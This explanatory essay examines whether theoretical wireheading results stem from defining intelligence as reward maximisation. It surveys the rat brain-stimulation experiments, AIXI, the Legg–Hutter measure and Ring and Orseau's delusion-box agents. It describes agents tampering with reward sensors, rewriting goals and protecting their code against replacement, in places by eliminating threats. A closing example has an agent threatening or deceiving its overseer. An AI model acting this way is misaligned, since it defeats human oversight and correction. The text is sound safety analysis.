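# Are wireheading results artefacts of defining intelligence as reward maximisation?

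## What is wireheading, and what does it mean to define intelligence by reward?

Wireheading means raising one's own score by taking over the process that produces it, instead of achieving what the score is meant to measure. The idea goes back to experiments in the 1950s with electrodes in the brains of rats. Researchers in artificial intelligence now apply it to machines that learn from reward, a number that measures how well the machine is doing. Theoretical work on idealised agents with unlimited computing power has repeatedly concluded that an agent that maximises reward will take control of its reward signal if it can. Much of that work starts from a mathematical definition that measures an agent's intelligence by the reward it earns, so the conclusion might result from this definition rather than be a fact about intelligence.

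### From rats to a chess-playing agent

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University and began to stimulate rats' brains electrically. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) recounts that he was aiming for a region of the midbrain that controls sleep, but in one rat the electrode missed and landed in a different nerve pathway. Olds gave this rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it walked into a certain corner of its box, and it kept coming back to the corner. By the second day he could steer it to almost any spot in the box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction.

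Olds and Milner (1954) published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. In the best-known version of the experiment, the rat could press a lever to send current into its own brain. After two to five minutes of learning, the first rat pressed about once every five seconds, for a second or so of current each time. When the experimenter cut the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Some critics suspected that the current merely forced a kind of seizure. Olds answered that rats would learn a maze to get the stimulation, much as hungry rats learn one to get food.

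One test by Olds is directly relevant to machines. He withheld food from a rat for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms. The rat received brain stimulation halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point, stopped there every time and never went on to the food. If the brain's reward system exists to steer animals towards things like food (a natural interpretation, though the experiment does not prove it), then the hungry rat was getting the reward signal without the food that the signal is supposed to lead it to.

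Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares the rat, which raised its reward by pressing a lever, to a learning machine, whose actions can raise the reward it observes. The comparison is imperfect because the experimenters built and wired the rat's lever, while a machine would have to find or make its own.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates wireheading in machines with a chess-playing agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. This reward is enough to make a moderately capable agent try to win. A sufficiently capable agent can instead alter its reward sensor so that it delivers the maximum reward whatever happens on the board. The number a judge issues after looking at the board then differs from the number the sensor delivers to the agent. Without tampering,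 the two agree. After tampering, the sensor delivers 1 even when the judge has issued −1, so an agent that maximises the delivered number loses no reward by tampering.

### Actions, percepts and goals

Theorists model such cases mathematically as a loop. At each time step t, the agent chooses an action, a_t, and the environment returns a percept, e_t. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward, the percept consists of an observation, o_t, and a reward, r_t. For the chess agent, the action is a move, the observation is the new position, and the reward is the number from the sensor. The environment is everything outside the agent, including not only the opponent and the board but also the judge and the wire that runs from the judge to the agent. Because the wire is part of the environment, the agent's actions can affect it.

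The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 and so on. An agent's policy, π, is a rule that takes the history and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment, ν, is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and returns a probability for each possible percept.

Neither rule contains a goal, so the agent also needs a utility function to score possible outcomes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines a utility function, u, that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of these numbers over time, with later ones counting for less. A reward maximiser is the special case in which the utility at each step is the reward the agent has just received, u = r_t.

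The loop does not require that choice. For chess, Everitt and Hutter also describe an agent that assigns utility 1 to winning positions and −1 to losing ones in its own model of the board. This is a world-state utility, which takes as input the state of the environment as the agent models it, not the number from the sensor.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any system, including people, dogs, robots and programs. They reviewed definitions proposed by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The rest of their work turns that sentence into a formula, which expresses goals in terms of reward.

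An agent needs some way to get its goal. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal in, but that would limit each agent to a single one. Explaining the goal in language requires too much of the agent, and it doesn't work well on cats and dogs either. They chose instead to give the agent a reward signal, as animal trainers do. They grant that this fixes the goal in a narrow sense, because the agent's goal is now to maximise reward. In a broader sense the goal stays flexible, because each environment determines what earns reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. Legg and Hutter therefore introduced reward as a general-purpose way to set tasks and did not derive it from a theory of what intelligent beings want. They even allow that an agent with no objective at all might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", though nobody could observe its intelligence.

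The "wide range of environments" became the set of all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. With π for the agent and ν for an environment, the measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π,ν)

The Greek capital upsilon, Υ, stands for the agent's intelligence, a single number. The sign Σ means to add up what follows over every environment ν in the set.

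V(π,ν), the value of agent π in environment ν, is the total reward the agent collects there, averaged over any randomness in either. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards are never negative and never add up to more than 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. (The chess agent's rewards of −1 and 1 would need rescaling to fit.) Because V measures total reward, an agent can sometimes do better by giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. In one of Legg and Hutter's toy environments, a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward at every step. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down on the next step gives a large one. Over those two steps the climber earns about five times as much as the rester, but an agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs.

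K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. The factor 2^(−K(ν)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits.

There are two reasons for giving simple environments more weight. The first is that the set of environments is infinite, and equal weights on all of them would not add up to a finite total, so some must count for more than others. The second is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter give the example of a standard intelligence test question, which asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10. Yet the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6, 8 for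 the first four values of k, and its fifth value is 58. Both answers fit the evidence, but people who answer 10 are favouring the simpler rule, and testers count that as the intelligent answer. Because the weights in Υ fall as complexity grows, agents that favour simpler rules also score higher on average.

An environment's simplicity does not determine how easy it is, though. An environment with a long description could still give the maximum reward whatever the agent did. The weights depend on the length of the description, not on how hard the reward is to get.

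For example, Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, has a very high V in the chess environment but a very low Υ. Chess is one of infinitely many environments, its fairly long description gives it a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action tends to bring reward after each observation and usually picks the best entry, because that program gets some reward in a great many simple environments.

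### AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter described some years before the measure existed. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in. Each hypothesis ν starts with weight 2^(−K(ν)). As percepts arrive, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of the hypotheses that predicted them well and lower the weight of the others. To choose an action, it considers the possible continuations of the history, calculates how likely each is under the weighted hypotheses, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. It repeats this calculation after each new percept.

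AIXI has the best expected result across all environments under the weights, but it does not come first in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note for every yes. The player does not know that they will be shot for saying yes in the thirteenth round. Saying yes is still the intelligent move, though a player who misses the pattern may survive by luck.

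AIXI's top ranking under Υ is also unsurprising, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. The measure and the agent are close to being the same idea, which matters when treating AIXI's behaviour as evidence about intelligence in general.

No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every input. The framework survives as a theoretical limit. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind with both Legg and Hutter among its authors, still treat it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence, while conceding that it has not led to practical algorithms that scale. They also name a limitation that bears on wireheading. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI itself is not, so AIXI cannot think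 of itself as part of the world it acts on. It can represent a wire that carries its reward. It cannot represent its own workings. (Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses this.)

### Tampering with percepts and rewriting the goal

The chess agent with the altered sensor has tampered with its percepts. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that changes its utility function instead. This agent plays through a text interface, typing moves such as "Knight F3" and receiving the position and a reward between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 for every history. Its percepts are still accurate after the change, so it receives a low reward when it loses, but its new utility function returns 1 even if it loses every game. It then only has to stop anyone from changing the function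 back.

This is goal rewriting. The broad definition of wireheading covers both tricks, but Everitt and colleagues reserve the word for the subversion of evidence or reward from the environment and class goal rewriting as self-modification. The distinction is useful because the mathematics differs and a proof about one trick does not carry over to the other. In the ordinary loop an action affects only the environment, which is enough to model a corrupted sensor. To model goal rewriting, Everitt and colleagues had to enlarge the loop so that each action also selects the utility function for the next step. As they note about their own theorem, an agent that would never touch its utility function might still alter the chess program so that it gives reward without a win.

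### Same ability, different goal

Would an equally capable agent with a different goal behave the same way? Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* offers a way to hold ability fixed. It defines an agent by its prior beliefs about environments, its available actions and observations, its utility function, and a horizon function that sets how much the future counts. All such agents plan by the same rule, so one can keep AIXI's beliefs, planning and actions and change only its goal. This is better than requiring equal scores on Υ, which counts only reward, because an agent pursuing something else will generally forgo some reward.

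Replacing reward with another utility function makes mathematical sense. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, observe that AIXI as it stands models only agents that "maximize an external reward signal". They replace the reward sum with other utility functions over histories and prove that an optimal policy still exists if the function is continuous (roughly, if events in the very distant future make very little difference to it). Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite time. A reward maximiser adds nothing more to its total at that point, but with a general utility function, someone has to decide what a history that breaks off is worth, or how to treat the missing predictions.

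"Behave the same way" also needs clarifying because, as Hibbard points out, an agent with no reward signal cannot seize one as the rat did. The nearest equivalent is tampering with percepts of any kind. Ring and Orseau model this with a delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its percepts before it receives them. The exact question is therefore whether two agents with the same beliefs, the same planning and the same access to a delusion box would both use it if one maximised reward and the other maximised something else.

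Perhaps wireheading is a fact about intelligence, because any agent that is capable enough will find the shortest route to a high score, whatever the score consists of. Or perhaps only agents whose utility depends on percepts wirehead, and a chess agent whose utility depends on the state of the world would leave its sensor alone and play chess. That agent might still swap its goal for an easier one, unless it judges the swap by its current goal. This is the reasoning behind goal-content integrity, the tendency of agents to protect their present goals. A designer could also leave the agent uncertain about its utility function and have it learn the right one from evidence, but the agent could then corrupt the evidence. Replacing percept-based utility with world-state utility may also be possible only in theory. If every goal that an engineer can actually build is a proxy, a measurable stand-in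 for what the engineer wants, then a world-state utility may have a shortcut of its own, somewhere other than the reward sensor.

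## Why does a universal agent take over its own inputs?

In 2011 Ring and Orseau asked which of four universal agents would use a delusion box. All four learn and plan in the same way, but only one maximises reward. Ring and Orseau argued that three of the four would use the box, including two that receive no reward, so reward can't be the whole explanation.

### One planner, four goals

The design that the four agents share generalises AIXI by leaving the prior beliefs, the utility function and the horizon function open.

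Each possible environment is a program, q, that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. The prior, ρ(q), is the agent's initial probability that q is the true environment. When a percept differs from a program's output, the agent discards that program. The weight of a history h, written ρ(h), is the sum of ρ(q) over all programs that fit h. Ring and Orseau's arguments do not depend on AIXI's particular prior.

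The utility of a history is u(h), and the horizon function, w(t,k), sets how much the utility at step k counts when the agent is planning at step t. Write ha for a history followed by an action, and hae for the same history after the next percept. Two equations then define value:

v(ha) = Σ ρ(e|ha) v(hae)

v(h) = w(t,|h|) u(h) + max v(ha)

The value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The value of a history is its weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. Each value is defined in terms of the other, so the agent works through every possible future before it takes the action with the highest value. Like AIXI, such an agent may be uncomputable. Ring and Orseau accept this because only an uncomputable agent is sure to find the best strategy for its goal.

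The four agents put different utility and horizon functions into these equations. In the table, m is a fixed number of steps.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count | Uses the delusion box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal seeker | 1 at the step when its percepts meet the goal (at most once), otherwise 0 | All steps, with the weight halving at each one | Yes, to show itself percepts that meet the goal |
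| Prediction seeker | 1 if it predicts its next percept correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally | Yes, to make its percepts predictable |
| Knowledge seeker | −ρ(h), which rises as the history rules out more programs | Only the step exactly m steps ahead | Not consistently |

The reward maximiser and the prediction seeker make the cleanest comparison, because they share a horizon function and differ only in utility. (Strictly, utilities in this framework lie between 0 and 1, and −ρ(h) does not. Adding 1 to it would fix that without changing any of the agent's choices.)

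Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs, though they give proofs where they can. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the arguments and agrees that they are not complete proofs. The general agent was also only a sketch. Wyeth and Hutter write that Orseau's framework "hints at (but does not rigorously develop)" a wide class of utility functions. Still, some of the arguments, including the one for the reward maximiser, are simple enough to check by hand.

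### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment holds everything the agent is supposed to deal with, such as the chessboard, the opponent and the judge. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. Each action consists of an ordinary action, such as a chess move, and a small program for the box. The inner environment responds with a percept, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the output. At first the box passes every percept through unchanged.

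The delusion box stands for any shortcut within the agent's reach, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau thought a real agent would probably find one, because anything acting in the physical world has a good deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own sensors. Everitt and Hutter later used a narrower version, a "self-delusion function" that alters only the reward.

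The box is more convenient than most real shortcuts would be. The agent can program it and make a chess move in the same step, so using it takes no extra time. The inner environment also has no access to the box's program, so a judge could not read the program and object.

The agent does not know at the start that its actions have two components and has to learn this from experience, like any other fact about the environment. Below, P is the agent's current probability that the box exists.

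### The reward maximiser's threshold

The reward maximiser can program the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau work out when it will do so by comparing a pessimistic estimate of its average reward per step with the box to an optimistic estimate without it.

If the agent tries to use the box, then with probability P the box exists and the reward is 1. If there is no box, the reward is at worst 0. The value of trying is therefore at least P.

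If the agent does not try, then with probability P there is a box but the agent ignores it and earns r̄, its expected reward without the box. With probability 1 − P there is no box, and Ring and Orseau assume that the agent then earns the maximum reward of 1. The value of not trying is therefore at most P·r̄ + (1 − P).

The box is certainly the better choice once P is greater than P·r̄ + 1 − P. Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r̄) > 1, or

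P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.5 per step without the box will use it once P exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. At P = 0.7, for example, using the box is worth at least 0.7 and not using it is worth at most 0.65. An agent that earns 0.9 per step has less to gain, so its threshold is higher, at 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Doing better at the intended task therefore raises the threshold, but the threshold reaches 1 only if the agent already earns the maximum reward. As Hibbard explains, exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1, so P will eventually exceed the threshold for any r̄ below 1.

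The formula gives the latest point at which the agent starts to use the box, but it could start much sooner. The estimates assume that the agent might lose all its reward by trying to use a box that isn't there. Suppose instead that the program has no effect when there is no box. The agent then earns r̄ if there is no box, whether it tries or not. Trying is therefore better by P(1 − r̄), which is positive for any P above zero, so even a slight suspicion that the box exists is enough for the agent to try.

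More careful reasoning would not prevent this. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. This design would not stop the agent from using the box, as Ring and Orseau note, because using the box is an improvement by the agent's own utility function.

### Would the agent find the box?

All this depends on P becoming high enough. In a footnote, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that its estimate of P is "as high as needed". A universal agent might not explore that much. Aslanides's thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), sets out a theorem about agents that, like AIXI, plan optimally by their own beliefs and consider every computable environment. In some environments, such an agent eventually settles on a policy that looks good enough, stops exploring and never achieves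 the best possible reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) adds that AIXI never overcomes the bias of its prior. One can even construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes the agent follow a chosen policy for as long as it expects some minimum reward from that policy. Such an agent might never try the action that would reveal the box.

So some reward maximisers would leave the box alone, and Ring and Orseau were too optimistic in expecting their learning agents to end up behaving like agents that know the true environment. But such an agent avoids the box only because it does not know about it, and an agent that explored better would find it. BayesExp, a modified version of the same kind of agent, switches to pure exploration whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount. *AIXIjs* reports a proof that BayesExp's average shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks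 to zero in the long run. In an environment with a delusion box, the best achievable reward is 1 at every step, so an agent whose average shortfall shrinks to zero there must end up using the box almost all the time, unless it can earn 1 at every step without it.

### Two agents that receive no reward

The goal seeker's utility depends only on whether its percepts meet the goal. Suppose the box needs n steps to display the shortest sequence of percepts that does so, and that reaching the goal in the inner environment takes l steps. Since this agent's horizon function halves the value of success with each step of delay, using the box is worth at least P·2^(−n), and doing the real work is worth at most 2^(−l). The agent uses the box no later than when

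P > 2^(n − l)

A chess agent's goal might be to receive an image of the board with its opponent in checkmate. The box can show this image in one step. If a real win takes 40 steps, the threshold is 2^(−39), or about one in 550 billion. The threshold is this low mainly because the agent is so impatient. A more patient agent would gain less from saving time, but the box would still spare it the risk of losing the game. If the real route is as short as the box's, the threshold is 1 and the argument gives no reason to use the box.

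The prediction seeker's only goal is to predict its next percept correctly, whatever that percept is. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the weight of the programs that still fitted the history, so learning an environment with prior weight ρ(q) takes about −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes. Suppose that all the environments containing a delusion box have a combined prior weight of 1/16, while the true environment, which is one of them, has a weight of 2^(−1000). The agent then needs only about four mistakes to become confident that it has a box, but about a thousand to learn the whole environment. It can therefore make the box output something trivial, such as endless zeros, and predict that perfectly long before it can predict the world.

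The reward maximiser overwrites one number in each percept and keeps receiving the rest, so it can still observe what is happening around it. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to drug use, except that the agent retains its ability to reason and take in information. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker, by contrast, have to replace the percepts themselves, so they can no longer observe the inner environment.

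### The knowledge seeker

The knowledge seeker gains almost no utility from percepts it creates itself. Its utility rises when a percept rules out programs that had fitted the history so far. If the agent sets the box to output zeros, every environment that contains a box predicts zeros, so the zeros rule out none of them. With the same illustrative figures, the agent gets higher utility from observing the inner environment, because those percepts can bring ρ(h) down towards 2^(−1000), whereas percepts from the box can never bring it below 1/16.

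Ring and Orseau make this argument for the optimal knowledge seeker, which knows the true environment when it plans but still calculates its utility from the original prior. In effect, it chooses the actions that would teach the most to an agent that did not already know the environment. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent will not use the box consistently. It could still use the box occasionally, for instance to run a program that swaps percepts one for one, since this would lose no information.

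Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that the agent prefers the inner environment if it cannot predict that environment and the box's programs cannot generate random percepts. Randomness is a problem because −ρ(h) rewards any percept the agent thought unlikely, whether or not the agent learned anything from it. *AIXIjs* describes how a knowledge seeker of this kind can get "hooked on noise", watching a detuned television for ever because every pattern of static is a surprise. A delusion box that could produce static would have the same effect.

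A later design removes this weakness by scoring each percept on how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this version information-seeking and the older one entropy-seeking. If an agent knows that a coin is fair, it can't predict the tosses but learns nothing from them, so only the entropy seeker keeps tossing. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, the first toss reveals which, and neither agent has a reason to toss it again. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that its information seeker does not treat noise as information, which means that a box full of static would not attract it. The paper also shows that the agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

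Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, programmed small versions of several of these agents for simple grid worlds. Their knowledge seekers differed from the reward-maximising agent only in the utility function. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), methods that reward information gain have strong theoretical guarantees but require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to visual tasks such as Atari games.

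Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, but its indifference to the box is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes an agent that needs no teacher and whose only aim is to explore its world completely. People could not ask such an agent to play chess, except in so far as chess is informative. Hibbard similarly objects that the knowledge seeker's utility and horizon functions are very specialised, while people will want agents that can pursue many different goals.

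### What the three goals have in common

The reward maximiser, the goal seeker and the prediction seeker all compute their utility from percepts. The reward maximiser uses the reward, which is one number within a percept. The goal seeker looks at a whole sequence of percepts, and the prediction seeker compares each percept with its forecast. For each agent, some sequence of percepts earns the maximum score, and the delusion box can produce that sequence. The score does not depend on where the percepts came from. Hibbard likewise says that Ring and Orseau's results concern utility functions defined only from observations. He responded by defining utility on the agent's model of the environment instead.

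This diagnosis needs a further condition to account for the knowledge seeker. Like the other three agents, it has no direct access to the world, and its utility, −ρ(h), is a function of the history. But it cannot be surprised by a percept that it wrote itself. The argument therefore requires a utility that depends on percepts and that the agent can satisfy with percepts it wrote itself. Most tasks that people would want to set would meet the second condition if the designer defined success by percepts. For example, an agent could easily fake a won game on a screen, a large bank balance or a healthy temperature reading.

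Letting the utility function depend on the agent's actions does not necessarily stop the agent from taking over its inputs. *a utility maximizing varient of aixi 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a version of AIXI whose utility depends on the entire sequence of actions and observations. It objects that this sequence still covers only what the agent can see, not what is happening outside. That objection is too strong as a general rule. The knowledge seeker's utility has the same inputs, and the box's output is uninformative to it because it has a record of what it told the box to do. But a utility function that receives the agent's actions may still ignore them, and then the box works as before.

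### Agents that can lose their code

So far the agents have risked nothing by using the box, because nothing could damage them. Ring and Orseau then made damage possible by placing the agent's code in the inner environment, where both the agent and the environment can rewrite it. They supposed that an infinitely fast outside computer runs whatever code is there. They also defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. One of their two main results is that a reward maximiser with a delusion box and modifiable code can behave exactly like this survival agent.

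The argument covers a special case in which only one other program can ever replace the agent's code, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The agent can still see everything in the inner environment, including its true reward, but the box alters the reward that it maximises. The optimal agent has the box deliver a reward of 1 as long as its original code is running, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton takes over. This matches the survival agent's utility, which is 1 exactly when the original code is intact. The two agents also have the same horizon, so they make the same choices. For both, the expected total over the next m steps is the expected number of those steps for which the code survives.

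In Ring and Orseau's special case, the risk of death does not stop the agent from using the delusion box. The box supplies the reward, so the agent puts all its planning into staying intact. Hutter suggested in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because it would die and earn little reward in the long run, though he pointed readers to Ring and Orseau's contrary argument.

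Ring and Orseau believe that the result holds more widely, "under reasonable circumstances". But it relies heavily on the agent getting the lowest possible reward when it loses its code. If the simpleton also set the reward to 1, the agent would have no reason to resist being replaced. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar dependence in AIXI-like agents. They model death as a permanent reward of 0, and show that shifting or rescaling the rewards can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. Death is the worst outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, but is as good as the best when they range from −1 to 0. An agent on the second scale could get 0 either by using a delusion box or by dying, so it would have no preference between the two.

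The survival agent can become overcautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which one action deletes the agent's code for a single step and then restores it. After enough bad experiences, the agent never tries that action again, so it never finds out if the action has become harmless.

The knowledge seeker also has to protect its code so that it can keep choosing informative actions. But Ring and Orseau argue that it does not become a survival agent. Survival alone does not achieve its goal, because an intact knowledge seeker that stays somewhere safe and dull learns nothing.

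The goal seeker and the prediction seeker face a conflict that the reward maximiser does not, because using the box stops them from seeing threats. The prediction seeker also risks a wrong prediction each time it looks at the world. What the goal seeker does depends on its goal. It might pursue the goal in the inner environment, if that is safe enough, or it might make itself safe first and then use the box. Ring and Orseau list hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways of becoming safe.

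## Does the reward-based definition of intelligence produce the result?

Ring and Orseau's argument about the reward maximiser does not use the Legg–Hutter measure. It needs an agent whose utility is its reward, that has enough evidence that the delusion box exists, and that can plan. Someone could reject Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and still accept every step. The definition instead influences which agent theorists choose to study. AIXI is a reward maximiser, and it counts as the ideal intelligent agent because it scores highest on a measure that adds up reward. Anyone who adopts that measure also has to accept what it implies about tampering.

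### Agents that decline to tamper score lower

The measure adds up performance over every computable environment whose total reward stays within its limit, and some of these environments allow tampering. A program that simulates a chess game, a judge, a reward sensor and a way to alter the sensor is an ordinary computable environment. The limit excludes environments that give a reward of 1 at every step for ever, as a delusion box can. But an environment can stay within the limit by shrinking its rewards, for example by multiplying the sensor's reading by 1/2 for the first reward, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. An agent that sets the sensor to its maximum of 1 before the first reward receives a total of 1, the most that the measure allows. An agent that does so just after the first reward still receives 0.5 from the rest.

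An example with invented numbers shows how altering the sensor can affect an agent's score. Suppose there are only two environments, with weights 1/4 and 1/8, and two agents that play chess equally well. In the first environment, neither agent can alter the sensor, and both earn 0.6. In the second, one agent alters the sensor before the first payment and earns 1, while the other leaves it alone and earns 0.6 by playing.

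Tamperer: 1/4 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.275

Abstainer: 1/4 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.6 = 0.225

The measure ranks the tamperer as the more intelligent of the two, although they are equally good at chess.

Reckless tampering does not give the highest score, though, because the full sum also includes environments in which the same action breaks the sensor and leaves it stuck at 0. Adding one of these to the toy sum, with weight 1/8, leaves an agent that always tampers at 0.275 and raises the abstainer by 0.075 to 0.3. An agent that can tell the environments apart, and tampers only where doing so increases its reward, does best with 0.35. An agent therefore loses score for abstaining only where it could have known that tampering would increase its reward.

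The penalty for not tampering may also be small. Describing a chess game with a sensor that the agent can alter will usually take a longer program than describing the game alone, and every extra bit halves the environment's weight in the score. An agent that leaves the sensor alone but does well everywhere else could still score very highly. Nobody can calculate how much it would lose, because the weights are uncomputable.

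### No true reward to compare with the delivered one

When the chess agent alters its sensor, the judge issues −1 but the sensor delivers 1, and the measure uses only the delivered number. Adding the judge's number to the formula would be difficult because Legg and Hutter define an environment as just the probabilities of the possible percepts after each history and action. Two arrangements that give the same probabilities are therefore the same environment, whatever happens inside them.

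In one arrangement, an agent pulls a lever that completes a task the designer wanted done, and a judge awards 1. In another, pulling the lever short-circuits the judge's wire, which then carries a 1. If the agent's observations are also the same in both cases, the measure treats the two as a single environment with a single weight, so it cannot count one as a success and the other as a failure. Ring and Orseau had to add structure before they could pose their question, so they divided the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. Repairing the measure by excluding environments that allow tampering would require similar structure, to specify which part is the sensor and what its reading should depend on.

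Legg and Hutter discuss a related problem in their reply to critics who objected that the universe need not keep an agent's total reward below 1. They grant that reward is strictly an interpretation of the state of the environment. People make this interpretation internally, as when someone touches something hot and feels pain, so perhaps reward should be part of the agent. But an agent with complete control over its reward "could simply give itself constant maximum reward", which would make the framework meaningless. They compare this to taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For simplicity, they made the goal system part of the environment.

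This prevents the agent from controlling its reward at the outset, but some environments let it gain control through its actions. In those environments, the best agent does what Legg and Hutter feared and gives itself the maximum reward. A separate goal system would prevent this only if the agent's actions could not affect it. Engineers can't simply assume that, as theorists can, because they have to build the goal system from parts the agent might reach.

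### Performance and motive

Υ depends only on an agent's policy, so two agents that always choose the same actions after the same histories get the same score, whatever they are trying to achieve. Legg and Hutter accept this. In response to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that passes a conversation test by looking up every answer in an enormous table, they say they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, provided that it performs well. A table listing AIXI's choices would score exactly as high as AIXI and would alter its sensor in the same situations, without having any goal.

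A high score therefore doesn't prove that an agent wants reward for its own sake. The agent might pursue reward as a means to something else, for instance because its operators shut down agents that score badly.

A low score doesn't prove a lack of ability either. Suppose an agent has AIXI's beliefs and planning, but its utility is the negative of its reward. It predicts and plans as well as AIXI but uses these abilities to avoid reward, so it gets the lowest possible Υ. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that acts at random as the least intelligent, but only among agents "that are not actively trying to perform badly". With that exception, they acknowledge that an agent can score below random because of what it is trying to do.

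A capable agent that ignores reward, such as Orseau's knowledge seeker, is a more realistic case. It collects reward only when reward happens to coincide with what it wants. A chess agent that wants to win would score well in environments that reward winning and badly in those that reward losing, though it plays the same way in both. Legg and Hutter mention a similar problem in tests on animals. When a tester uses rewards to set a task, the result doesn't separate the ability to learn what the task is from the ability to solve it. An agent that doesn't care about reward has no reason to take up the task, even if it understands what the tester wants.

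Legg and Hutter could fairly reply that they wanted to measure how well an agent does at whatever task it faces, and that an agent set on one goal is less flexible. This is a good reason to use their measure when choosing an agent for many different jobs. But the expert definitions they collected are mostly about goals. The computer scientist John McCarthy, for example, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". By that standard, the agent that minimises its reward seems as intelligent as AIXI. Legg and Hutter added the requirement that the goal be reward when they turned their informal definition into a formula.

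The measure could still affect what people build. If engineers selected agents by an approximation of Υ, using test environments with sensors the agents could alter, they would tend to select agents that altered the sensors. The measure would then favour wireheading in practice, even though it attributes no motive to any agent.

### AIXI with a different goal

If AIXI's way of learning and planning also works for other goals, reward is not essential to it. Before Ring and Orseau presented their four agents, *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) had already described an agent whose utility function takes a complete sequence of perceptions as its input.

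In a 2012 LessWrong post, *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch proposed replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function over histories. Her example was an agent that gets a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. A sufficiently clever AIXI would see that it need not further Bob's goals, because it could also threaten him, deceive him or get someone else to replace him. If a small computer calculated the reward instead, the agent might reprogram it. Heinisch compared AIXI to someone who watches bars on a screen and wants them as high as possible, without connecting them to anything in the world. She hoped a utility function could tie the agent's efforts to actual patterns in its environment.

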